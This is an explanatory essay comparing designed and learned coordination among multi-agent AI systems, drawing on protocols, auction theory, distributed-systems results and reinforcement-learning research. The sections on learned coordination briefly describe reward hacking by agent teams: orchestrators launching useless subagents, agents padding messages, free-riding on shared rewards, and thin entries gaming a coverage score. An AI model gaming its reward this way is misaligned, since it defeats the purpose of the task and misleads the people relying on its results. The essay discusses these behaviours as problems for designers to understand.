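# Should coordination among AI agents be learned or designed?

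## What it means to design or to learn coordination

When several AI agents work on one task, coordination determines which agent does what, who communicates with whom, and when the work ends. People can design coordination by writing rules before the agents start. Agents can also learn it through training, in which they attempt many tasks, a scoring rule grades the group's results, and the habits that led to better results become more common. Teams of agents already search the web, write software, and look for security flaws, and their builders disagree about how much of the coordination to design and how much to leave to training.

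### Agents and the software around them

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools and seeing the results. A tool may be a web search, a spreadsheet or a command line. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to read and write prose and code. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent by its closed loop, in which it observes, acts, looks at what happened and adjusts. Their definition excludes a single question to a chatbot and a script that runs the same commands whatever comes back.

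To do this, a model needs a harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools, memory, permissions and limits. Guo and colleagues treat an agent as a model plus a harness, and divide the harness's work into six jobs: showing the model its surroundings, choosing what goes into its context (the limited amount of text it can take in at once), running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and progress, and checking the work.

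A multi-agent system is several agents, often copies of one model, that affect each other's work. Even copies work from different information, because each has its own instructions and context. Many systems have an orchestrator, which divides the task and assigns the parts to agents called subagents, which report back to it. The orchestrator may be an agent itself or a short conventional program.

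Written coordination mostly consists of workflows and protocols. A workflow is an explicit plan of steps, roles and hand-offs that agents follow. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* contrasts workflows, where code fixes the path, with systems in which the model directs its own process. A protocol is a fixed set of permitted messages, with rules on who may send each one and when. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, for example, each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a standard profile of its identity, capabilities and provider. *Holos* (Nie, Guo et al., 2026) uses the protocol to let agents built on different software find each other on a platform meant for millions of agents.

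Learned coordination usually comes from reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Designers don't have to specify those choices. The weakness is reward hacking, in which the system gets a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists forms of it that are specific to teams. An orchestrator that gets extra reward for parallel work can start subagents that do nothing useful. If a judge scores every message, agents pad their messages. When the whole team shares one reward, an agent can contribute almost nothing and still receive it.

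### Five decisions

Zhang's survey covers attempts, through May 2026, to train teams of language-model agents. It divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start another agent, which agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Builders can fix each decision in code or in a prompt (the written instructions a model receives) or shape it through training, and they can design some decisions and train others.

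Starting another agent costs money and takes time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a web-research product whose early versions would start 50 subagents for a simple query. The engineers wrote rules into the lead agent's prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The learned alternative is to give the model the option of starting subagents during training and use the reward to teach it when to do so, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system.

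*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) replaces prompting with training as the way to choose which agent acts next. In its setting, several agents take turns repairing a draft plan for a problem written in a formal language. An earlier system prompted a large general-purpose model to choose the next agent at every step. The newer system uses a policy (a learned rule for choosing an action in a given situation), trained to pick among 21 agents by imitating runs that ended in a valid plan. When the system runs, hard-coded rules make some of the choices and the trained policy makes the others.

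Communication covers the content, length and format of messages, and who can read them. Anthropic's engineers first let the lead agent send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers then required the lead agent to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Training can also shape what agents write by scoring individual messages. One method in Zhang's survey replaces a message with a different one and estimates how much the group's result would have changed.

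A simple program can combine results by counting votes or pasting sections together. An agent can also learn to combine them, as in the method Zhang describes, which trains a main agent to read its subagents' summaries and continue from them.

For stopping, the usual written rule is a cap on the number of steps. Zhang went through a pool of 84 works and found none, as of 4 May 2026, that trained this decision directly. Researchers have since filled the gap. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a small controller that learns from recorded full runs whether to go on or to cut the remaining steps. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, went further and put "stop" among the orchestrator's ordinary moves. At each turn their orchestrator either names a worker and picks which earlier outputs that worker may read, or ends the task. The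 workers stay frozen, meaning that training does not change them, and the orchestrator learns to maximize

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R - \lambda \sum_{k} c_{j_k}\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the score of the finished task, between 0 and 1, $c_{j_k}$ is the cost of the $k$-th call, which goes to worker $j_k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and runs. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much cost counts against the score, so a further call is worthwhile only if it improves the score by more than its weighted cost. The orchestrator learns when to stop making calls, but a person chooses $\lambda$, and with a different $\lambda$ it would learn to stop at a different point.

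### One report on 20 companies, done four ways

Suppose a client wants a report that covers the boards, revenue and any lawsuits of 20 companies and ends with a comparison. Anthropic tested its research system on a similar task, finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent that searched slowly in sequence failed, while a lead agent that split the job among subagents found the answers.

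In a fixed pipeline, a program reads the list of 20 companies and starts one agent for each. Every agent gets the same instructions and fills in the same form. The program pastes the forms into a template, passes the result to one more agent for the comparison, and ends. People wrote all of the coordination, and the models' training contributed only the searching, reading and writing. If two of the companies merged last month, the client gets two entries for one firm unless somebody planned for mergers.

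A prompted lead replaces that program with a model that has had no training in running a team. It is prompted to split the work, give each subagent a clear objective and stop once the report is complete. It might start 20 subagents, or five with four companies each, and if it detects the merger, it can drop one assignment. People wrote the advice, the tools and the limits, and the model determines the rest during the run. Anthropic's research system, as its engineers describe it, is of this kind. They relied mainly on rewording prompts to fix bad coordination.

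A trained orchestrator begins as the same sort of model, then practises by leading many such reports. Each finished report earns a score for accuracy minus a penalty for the work it took, and the delegation choices that led to good scores become more likely. The subagents stay frozen. After enough practice, the orchestrator might bundle four small firms into one assignment, put two agents on a conglomerate, and order a second check of revenue figures only, because those are what its subagents most often get wrong. Nobody wrote those rules, but people did write the scoring rule, pick the practice tasks and build the harness. A careless scoring rule will lead to worse reports. If the score counts companies covered, for example, the orchestrator can learn to hand in 20 thin entries. According to Zhang, training only the orchestrator is the cheapest arrangement and the most common in practice,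 though it cannot make the subagents any better at their own work.

In a trained team, the subagents learn too. A subagent may learn to attach a source and a date to every figure because such reports led to better scores, while the orchestrator learns to stop asking for them. The training method now has to determine which agent or decision deserves credit for the group's result, a problem known as credit assignment. People still write the reward, the tasks and the harness, but the agents learn how to write and respond to each other's messages through training.

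| Decision | Fixed pipeline | Prompted lead | Trained orchestrator | Trained team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to start another agent | Code: one per company | Lead model, guided by written advice | Learned | Learned |
| Whom to give a task | Code | Lead model | Learned | Learned |
| How to communicate | Fixed instructions and form | Lead model, guided by written advice | Learned by the orchestrator only | Learned on both sides |
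| How to combine results | Code and a template | Lead model | Learned | Learned |
| When to stop | Code: all forms are in | Lead model, under a written cap | Learned if stopping is a move in training, otherwise a written cap | Learned if stopping is a move in training, otherwise a written cap |

Even the trained team involves a good deal of design. Zhang points out that the harness of a deployed product stays fixed while the model trains, and that it determines what the model sees and which actions it can take. In another harness, the trained model is in practice a different policy. However, Guo and colleagues describe researchers starting to search for and optimize parts of the harness itself.

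It can also be hard to tell from outside which of the four a system uses. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both let agents write software in parallel, but Zhang found nothing in the public material on whether their training targeted coordination. A lead agent that appears to rely only on prompting may also have been trained to coordinate.

### Improvised coordination

The prompted lead agent is hard to classify as either designed or learned. People advised it but did not write its plan, and nobody trained it for the team. Most of what it does is improvised coordination, meaning that agents work out how to coordinate while running, using their general ability, without a protocol or training for that team. Language models can attempt this because they can read. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that they can coordinate from a written description of the situation,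 without the many practice rounds that earlier methods required.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a purer case, with no lead agent. The researchers told 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a shared forum. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that the agents chose their own targets and gradually specialized. With one model they found 266 flaws, against 21 for separate agents searching areas marked out in advance. The difference is much less lopsided than those totals suggest, because the agents with the forum also produced about four times as much text and searched more code. Within the same core directories, the cost per flaw was roughly equal.

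It is harder to say how improvisation compares with training. In the test environment of *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best language model scored only 17.5% on coordination at the hardest level, with no training for that environment. Agents trained there for a billion steps did about as poorly, at 17.6%.

Improvised coordination also tends to depend on some design. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups that invented their own roles beat designed hierarchies by 14%, but only with a strong model and a suitable protocol. With weaker models, the rigid hierarchies did better. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a separate agent and had the agents share things like a budget. In all four settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Naming a leader and clearly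 stating priorities helped with the shared budget.

Distinguishing improvised coordination from learned coordination changes how to interpret experiments. When an unscripted team beats a scripted one, the result is evidence against the script, but it provides little evidence about training teams, because in many such experiments nobody trained the team. Improvised coordination can also improve simply because a company releases a better general model.

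### Three positions

One position is that people should design coordination by writing the roles, messages and stopping rules, adding complexity only where a simpler arrangement fails. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) similarly offers five patterns and recommends starting with the simplest one that could work.

Advocates of learned coordination expect agents trained with reward on real tasks to find better ways of working together than people can write down. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) takes this view and argues that teams built from elaborate prompts are unlikely to last.

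The mixed position is that agents should learn to coordinate within designed limits. Training determines how they divide and discuss the work, while people set the permissions, budgets and checkpoints. Anyone who holds this position still has to choose which of the five decisions should be learned and which should be designed.

The disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether designed structure stays useful as models improve. Harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) warns that these assumptions become outdated. The second is whether agents can work with partners they have never met, such as another company's agents. The third is how far anyone can predict the behaviour of the whole system. The fourth is whether humans can oversee it, which means reading what the agents write to each other, stopping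 them, and knowing who is responsible for the result.

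## The case for designed protocols

A designed protocol exists before any agent runs, so an engineer can read it, find a point where two agents would each wait for the other, and change the rule that causes the wait. To find the same fault in a team that has learned to coordinate, the engineer has to run the team many times and see whether it gets stuck. A protocol also needs no training data, so a company can use one on the first day of a new kind of work, when it has no past runs to learn from and no scoring rule that it trusts. The rules apply to roles, whichever agents fill them. If one rule sends every report to the agent that assigned the task, reports will still go there after the company replaces one model with another, provided that the harness rejects messages that break the rule.

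*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) implements this separation of roles from agents in software. According to the paper, most frameworks for teams of language models bundle the choice of which models work together with the method for combining their results. Its system, IMACS, takes the organization from an explicit configuration, so an experimenter can change either the models or the organization while holding the other fixed, and see which one made the difference.

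Written structure also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) compares the common arrangements in current systems, which now share a set of controls through public standards for agent messages. It finds that a hierarchy of supervisors best fits how companies already govern their software, because a particular agent is responsible. Pipelines are often easier to evaluate because each stage has a clear boundary and a defined output, while discussion among equals is harder to audit.

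### The Contract Net Protocol

The classic designed protocol predates language models by decades. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers in which no single machine knew enough to solve the whole problem. Agents bid for contracts, which matches each task with a free agent suited to it. The agent that offers a task is its manager, and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. These roles apply only to that contract, so one agent can manage some tasks while it works on others.

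Smith's test case was a simulated network of sensors and processors that kept a map of vehicle traffic. The best set of sensors for a processor was one spread across its area, while the best processor for a sensor was the nearest. Bidding accounts for both criteria because sensors choose where to bid and processors choose among the bids.

Now take the report on 20 companies, with one agent holding the client's request and ten research agents available. The manager begins with an announcement for each company. The message has four main slots:

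| Slot | Smith's sensor network | The company report |
|---|---|---|
| What the task is | Extract signals; the manager's position | Profile one German carmaker: board, revenue, lawsuits |
| Who may bid | Agents with a sensor, in area A | Agents with access to the German company register |
| What a bid must contain | Position; name and type of each sensor | Databases available; estimated cost |
| Deadline for bids | 17:30 on 28 February 1979 | Two minutes from now |

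Each research agent checks whether it is eligible and ranks the announcement against the others it has received. When it is free, it bids on the task it ranked highest and supplies only the information the manager asked for. If it lacks something the manager could send, such as a template for the profile, it lists that in the bid.

The manager ranks the bids as they come in. It can award the contract before the deadline if a satisfactory bid arrives. The award message contains whatever the contractor needs to begin. Losing bidders receive no message, because Smith judged that rejections would add too much traffic.

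The contractor then does the work and sends a report, and it can send interim reports if the job is long. It can also subcontract part of the job. If the carmaker has forty lawsuits, the contractor might announce the legal part as a separate contract and become the manager of whichever agent wins it. The manager can cancel a contract at any time, which also ends every subcontract beneath it.

The protocol can also handle the merger that the fixed pipeline could not. The contractor for one of the merged companies can report the merger while still working, and the manager can cancel the other contract. The designer of the Contract Net only had to foresee that an agent might learn something partway through its task and that a manager might need to cancel a contract, not that companies might merge.

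The protocol also covers several kinds of failure. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can notice and announce the task again. If nobody bids, the manager can ask the agents to say immediately whether they are busy, ineligible or ranking the task low. It can then wait if they are all busy, or loosen the entry conditions if they are all ineligible. A new agent joins by listening for announcements and bidding. In Smith's network, no single breakdown could block all the bidding, because any agent could offer tasks. But in the company report, one agent holds the client's request, and losing that agent would stop the job.

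The number of messages is easy to work out in advance. For one company, the manager sends the announcement to ten agents, receives up to ten bids, sends one award and receives one report. That is at most 22 messages, or $2n + 2$ for $n$ research agents. Twenty companies take 440 messages if every agent bids on everything. Smith's version needs fewer, because only free agents bid, and each makes at most one bid at a time. If each company attracts one acceptable bid, the total is 260: 200 announcements, and 20 each of bids, awards and reports. If the manager already knows the right agent for every company, it can skip the bidding, and each company takes only an award, an acceptance and a report, for a total of 60.

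In an open discussion where each of the ten agents writes to the other nine, one round takes 90 messages. With 100 agents, a round takes 9,900, while the Contract Net needs at most 202 to place one task and get the result back. Smith worried about crowded communication channels, but with language models the larger burden is reading, since every message takes up some of the receiving agent's context.

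Smith wrote that the protocol best suits problems that break down into fairly independent subtasks and need little global information. The twenty profiles fit this description, but the final comparison does not.

### Getting honest bids

Smith's agents had no reason to misstate what they could do, since they all served the same user. An agent that belongs to another company may try to win the contract even if it is not the cheapest. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed an auction that removes the reason to lie about costs. In the version for buying work, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid.

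Suppose three agents bid to profile a company, and the work would cost them 4, 7 and 9 dollars. If they all bid their true costs, the 4-dollar agent wins, receives the second-lowest bid of 7 dollars and gains 3. If it bid 6, it would still win and receive 7, but if it bid 8, it would lose the contract. The 7-dollar agent could win only by bidding below 4, and then it would receive 4 dollars for work that cost it 7.

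The general argument is short. Let $c$ be an agent's true cost and $m$ the lowest bid among its rivals. Its gain is

$$\text{gain} = \begin{cases} m - c & \text{if it bids less than } m \\ 0 & \text{if it bids more than } m \end{cases}$$

An agent's bid determines whether it wins, but not how much it is paid if it does. Winning is profitable when $m$ is above $c$ and unprofitable when $m$ is below $c$, and a bid of $c$ wins in the first case and loses in the second. No other bid can do better, whatever the rivals do. If the winner were paid its own bid instead, the 4-dollar agent would try to bid just under 7 dollars. It would have to guess its rivals' costs, and if it guessed too high, the work would go to a more expensive agent.

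This result depends on several assumptions. Each agent must know its own cost, but an agent about to open an unfamiliar court file often doesn't. The cost of one task must not depend on who wins another, but an agent that has just read one bank's accounts can probably profile a rival bank more cheaply. The finished work must be equally good whoever does it, or the cheapest bidder may be the most careless. The bidders must also not collude. If the 7-dollar agent agreed to bid 9, the winner would receive 9.

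Vickrey's argument also requires that the agents care about the payment. Ten copies of one model inside a single company's product earn nothing for themselves, so their bids are only estimates, and the argument gives no reason to trust them. The argument is stronger for markets where AI agents trade with each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly in such markets.

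### Standing rules

Bidding requires messages for every task. A standing rule can prevent some conflicts without any messages, as drivers avoid each other by keeping to one side of the road. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the theory of such rules in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), with traffic laws for mobile robots as their main example. They define a social law as a set of prohibitions, each forbidding an action in certain situations. The designer fixes the law before the agents start. For the company report, a law might forbid agents from editing a company's page unless they hold that company's contract, so that no agent overwrites another's work.

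A law can be too weak to prevent collisions or so strict that the agents can't do their jobs. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore picked out the states that matter to each agent, such as a robot being at a loading bay. They call a law useful if every agent can get from any of these states to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proved that finding a useful social law, one that restricts agents' actions but still lets each agent reach its goals, is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long on large cases. They also described restricted kinds of system in which the search is fast. The result is partly a problem for designers, because no known procedure can reliably find good rules for every large system in a practical amount of time. But it concerns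 the hardest cases, and people seldom search blindly. They take a rule that has worked elsewhere, such as one-way lanes or one owner for each page, and check whether it works in the new system.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions leads to a standing rule about when agents should communicate. In *Teamwork* (1991), they asked how a team differs from several agents that happen to have the same goal. Suppose two agents are trying to find out whether a company has settled a lawsuit, and one finds the settlement. If it has only a private goal, it can stop there, and its partner will go on searching.

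In Cohen and Levesque's account, members of a team have a stronger commitment. Each member pursues the goal until it concludes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. It then takes on the goal of making this conclusion mutually believed, meaning that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The commitment ends only when the team has reached this mutual belief.

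An engineer can write a one-line protocol rule requiring an agent to tell its partners before it moves on from a shared task that it concludes is finished, hopeless or pointless. This helps the team decide when to stop. The full theory requires complete mutual belief, which agents can't reach on a network that may lose messages, no matter how many confirmations they send. In practice, a notice and an acknowledgement are usually enough.

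### Work that needs no coordination

Some work doesn't need any of this. The CALM theorem, which Joseph Hellerstein and Peter Alvaro explain in *Keeping CALM*, identifies which computations a group of machines can carry out consistently without coordinating. The name stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program is monotonic if new information can add to its output but never forces it to withdraw anything. If $P(S)$ is the output from a set of facts $S$, then

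$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; P(S) \subseteq P(T)$$

According to the theorem, the programs that can run consistently without coordination are exactly the monotonic ones.

Listing every lawsuit against the 20 companies is monotonic, so ten agents can add lawsuits to a shared list in any order, without consulting each other, and end up with the same list. Listing the companies with no lawsuits is not monotonic, because one late discovery removes a name. The agents have to establish that the search is over before anyone publishes that list. The merger also requires coordination, because someone has to replace two entries with one.

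Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, uses the theorem to explain a result in travel planning. Ou, Vaduguru and Fried gave a team of agents a shared notebook that they could add to but not edit, along with an orchestrator that directed their discussion. The team's plans passed 25% of the time, against 7.5% for a single agent, and the notebook reduced errors from invented details more than the orchestrator did. According to Meiklejohn, the notebook needed no locks or version control because no agent ever withdrew a note. This explains why the notes stayed consistent, but they could still be wrong. If an agent writes down a false hotel price, every agent will read it, and correcting it means withdrawing the note.

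The theorem mainly saves designers effort. They can let the parts of a job that only collect information run without coordination, and focus their rules on the points where agents replace something, delete it or declare it complete.

Meiklejohn wrote in April 2026 that nobody had rigorously applied this kind of theory to teams of language models. By November, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, had used the study of networked computers to predict how such teams perform. They found that the benefit of adding agents followed classical laws of distributed computing and was limited by the structure of the task. Under Amdahl's law, the best known of these, if 90% of the work on the company report can be shared out and 10% can't, ten agents finish at most $1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) \approx 5.3$ times faster than one. A designer can also calculate,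 before paying for any agents, that the speed-up will stay below tenfold however many are added.

### Calculating when to delegate

In *The Orchestrator Bottleneck*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) complain that companies choose a delegation strategy once, when they build a system, and never revisit it. An orchestrator can delegate tasks one after another, in parallel, or through several levels of delegation. Paul and Nandy derive threshold conditions under which each of these three strategies takes the least money and time combined, given the agents' abilities, costs and trust limits and which tasks depend on which.

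A toy case shows what a condition of this sort can look like. Suppose that $n$ profiles are independent of each other, and each takes $t$ minutes and costs $c$ dollars. Briefing an agent costs $h$ dollars, and each minute of waiting costs the client $w$ dollars. One agent working through the whole list costs $h + nc + wnt$, while $n$ agents working side by side cost $nh + nc + wt$. The difference is

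$$(h + nc + wnt) - (nh + nc + wt) = (n-1)(wt - h)$$

Working in parallel is therefore cheaper when waiting for one profile costs more than briefing one agent ($wt > h$). If a profile takes six minutes and a minute of waiting costs 10 cents, waiting for it costs 60 cents, so the client should pay for parallel agents if a briefing costs 25 cents. If the report can wait until morning and a minute costs only 1 cent, one agent should do all the profiles.

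Paul and Nandy also built an orchestrator that examines the dependencies in each job and picks a strategy. They tested it on document processing, compliance review and the sorting of incident reports. *The Orchestrator Bottleneck* reports that the orchestrator cut costs by 28–42% compared with always delegating in sequence, while task completion fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. A company that had already chosen a good structure for its work would presumably save less. On highly parallel jobs, a system fixed in parallel mode was still the fastest because it spent no time choosing a strategy. In hierarchical systems, once coordination used more than roughly 15% of all tokens (the units of text that models read and write), this overhead began to cancel out the benefit of better planning.

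### A prover built from management research

Some of the best recent evidence for design comes from mathematics. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong et al., 2026), a project at Northeastern and Stanford, used ideas from research on human organizations to build a multi-agent system that solves research-level problems. Agents that work together tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which the researchers call an "idea basin" and compare to groupthink in human committees. But agents that work alone can't build on or correct each other's ideas.

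The researchers' answer was to organize the work in phases. The system explores alternative approaches, and a team then checks each promising answer. They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a collection called ArXivMath:

| Organization | Problems solved | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | |
| A team of four | 57% | 22 points |
| Phased organization | 78% | 21 points |

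The model was the same throughout, so the gains came from how the researchers organized the agents. On a set of 23 problems, each gain amounts to about five problems, and the exact gains could easily be different on another set. Still, luck is unlikely to explain why one organization solved more than twice as many problems as independent agents. This result is also evidence against the idea, which the results of *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* might suggest, that only weak models benefit from written structure. It doesn't show whether later models will still need such phases.

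In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task. Management researchers have long found the same thing in companies, and they call it contingency theory.

### When the designer can't foresee the task

That finding leads to the main objection to designed coordination, that a designer has to know in advance what the task will be like. Zou (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, argues that when nobody knows the structure of the solution, nobody can specify useful roles beforehand, so the team has to learn from experience how to organize itself. In the paper's experiments, agents learned teamwork strategies from a few dozen practice problems, then averaged 66.7% on five sets of mathematics and physics questions,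 compared with 58.7% for the strongest member given the same amount of computation. This is good evidence that a team can learn to organize itself, but because the comparison is with a single agent, it doesn't show whether a well-written protocol would have done worse.

Defenders of design reply that a protocol can fix the form of an exchange and leave its content open. The Contract Net, for example, has a slot for describing the task, and agents can put any task in it. In 1980, however, Smith admitted that filling the slots for a particular field "remains the difficult task of the user", who had to supply the special vocabulary and often the procedures for ranking tasks and bids. Language models have removed much of that work. An agent can now read an announcement in plain English, judge whether the job suits it and write a sensible bid, even if nobody has programmed it for that kind of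 job.

The mathematical prover is an even better answer to Zou. Its designers didn't need to know what the proofs would look like, because exploring several approaches and then checking the promising ones is a reasonable way to attack almost any hard problem whose solution is easier to recognize than to find. Zou's results fit this, since his teams gained most on questions where the agents could tell correct reasoning from incorrect once they saw it.

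The reply works less well when the protocol's form doesn't suit the task. The Contract Net works only if someone can divide the task into parts before the bidding starts. In some investigations, each discovery changes what the parts are, and the agents would spend their time cancelling and reissuing contracts. A designer can write a different protocol for such cases, but then someone has to recognize when to use it. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses a learning algorithm that picks a protocol and improves its choices based on rewards. In a controlled study, the algorithm beat every fixed protocol.

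## The case for learning coordination, and why it is hard

If a learning algorithm can choose among written protocols better than any fixed choice, it may also find ways of coordinating that nobody has written down. Advocates of learning expect this because the best way to divide a job depends on facts that designers rarely know in advance. For the company report, these include how many court files an agent can read before it starts to miss things, and whether a second check is worthwhile. A designer has to guess, but a team of agents can find out by attempting thousands of reports, and can practise again after the company replaces the model.

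Designers also can't list every situation a team will meet. They can write general rules, as Smith did when he let managers cancel any contract, but a manager still has to judge when cancelling is worthwhile. That depends on how far the contractor has got and how long a replacement would take, and practice is one way to learn to judge it.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for learning in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a system. But in slightly more time than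 a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and general methods can make better use of it.

In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most computer-chess researchers were trying to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In each case, human knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale.

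Hand-written coordination may also fit this pattern. Engineers write down how they think a team of agents should work, perhaps with a manager, some researchers and a checker, and the system improves at once. Sutton lists "multiple agents" among the subjects for which he thinks researchers should stop building in simple ways of thinking. If the pattern holds, teams that learn from practice will eventually outperform teams that follow a hand-written design.

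However, that remark is about what goes into an agent's mind, and a protocol can sit outside it. The chess and Go programs that discovered their own strategies still played by rules that people had written. People also have to set a spending limit, because it depends on what the company is willing to pay, which can't be computed from the task. The essay also accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term, and it gives no way to tell when a particular hand-built system will fall behind. A company that needs the report next month may be right to use one. Search also counts as a general method, so a system that tries several team structures on each job and keeps the best result would fit the lesson without any training.

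The lesson therefore applies best to choices such as how to split up the research, where people can score the results and the team can try again. It offers little guidance on permissions or responsibility.

### The formal problem

Researchers usually describe learning in a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the agents' actions. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it with eight ingredients:

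| Symbol | Meaning | In the company report |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{I}$ | The agents | Ten research agents |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | Possible states of the world | What the sources contain and what the agents have written |
| $\mathcal{A}_i$ | Actions open to agent $i$ | Open a file, record a figure, send a message |
| $\Omega_i$ | What agent $i$ can observe | The page it has just opened |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | How likely each next state is, given the state and everyone's actions | How the draft changes |
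| $\mathcal{O}$ | How likely each set of observations is | What each search returns |
| $R$ | One reward, shared by all agents | The score of the report |
| $\gamma$ | How much later rewards count, from 0 to just under 1 | Whether a good score tomorrow is worth less than one today |

Each agent has a policy $\pi_i$, which takes the agent's own history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The agents look for the set of policies that maximizes

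$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$. All the agents want the same thing, so any failure comes from poor coordination or poor individual work, and never from a conflict of interest.

Coordination is still hard to learn. If ten agents each have five possible actions, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, joint actions at every step, too many to try one by one. Each agent's partners are also learning, so an action that worked well last week may fail this week.

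The definition is also for a fixed number of agents, but an orchestrator can start new ones during a job. Zhang extends the definition to let the set of agents change.

### The climbing game

Two agents can fail to coordinate even when there is no hidden state and each makes only one decision per round. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the climbing game. One agent picks a row of a payoff table while the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell where the row and column meet. They play many rounds without seeing the table.

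| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At first, both agents try actions at random. For the row agent, row 1 averages $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 \approx -6.3$, row 2 about −5.7 and row 3 about 1.7. The column agent's averages are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Each agent's third action has the highest average, so both start to favour it and receive 5, although 11 was available.

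In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the agents then improved their rewards a little. While its partner played column 3, the row agent discovered that row 2 yielded 6. The column agent later discovered that column 2 yielded 7 against row 2. They stayed there because neither could do better by changing its action alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The first cell is also an equilibrium, but the agents cannot reach it safely. Suppose the row agent chooses row 1 with probability $p$ and row 2 otherwise. Column 1 then yields $11p - 30(1-p)$ on average, while column 3 yields $6(1-p)$. Column 1 is the better choice only when $p$ is above $36/47$, or about 77%. Similarly, row 1 is the row agent's better choice only when the column agent is likely enough to choose column 1. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem relative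 overgeneralisation, in which agents settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average against arbitrary choices by a partner.

Newer learning methods can get stuck in the same way. When Lyu and colleagues ran two of them 50 times each, the agents settled on a payoff of 5. They may have stopped trying other actions too early to start moving toward higher payoffs. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses a version of the game with 25 rounds per episode, where perfect play earns 275. In that version, *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports 175 for MAPPO, a popular method, or 7 a round.

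A designer who knew the table could solve the game with one rule, "always play your first action", and the agents would get 11 from the first round. Claus and Boutilier mention conventions and communication as other ways to solve such problems. But the designer has to know at least which pair of actions is best. If the designer guesses wrong, the convention could keep the agents at 5 permanently.

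Learners can also reach 11 if they are optimistic, which means judging each action by its best possible result if the partner cooperates. For the column agent's three actions, those results are 11, 7 and 6, so an optimist keeps trying column 1 despite the losses. The method in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* earned the full 275. Optimism is risky when luck affects the reward, because an agent may stick with a bad action that once went well by chance.

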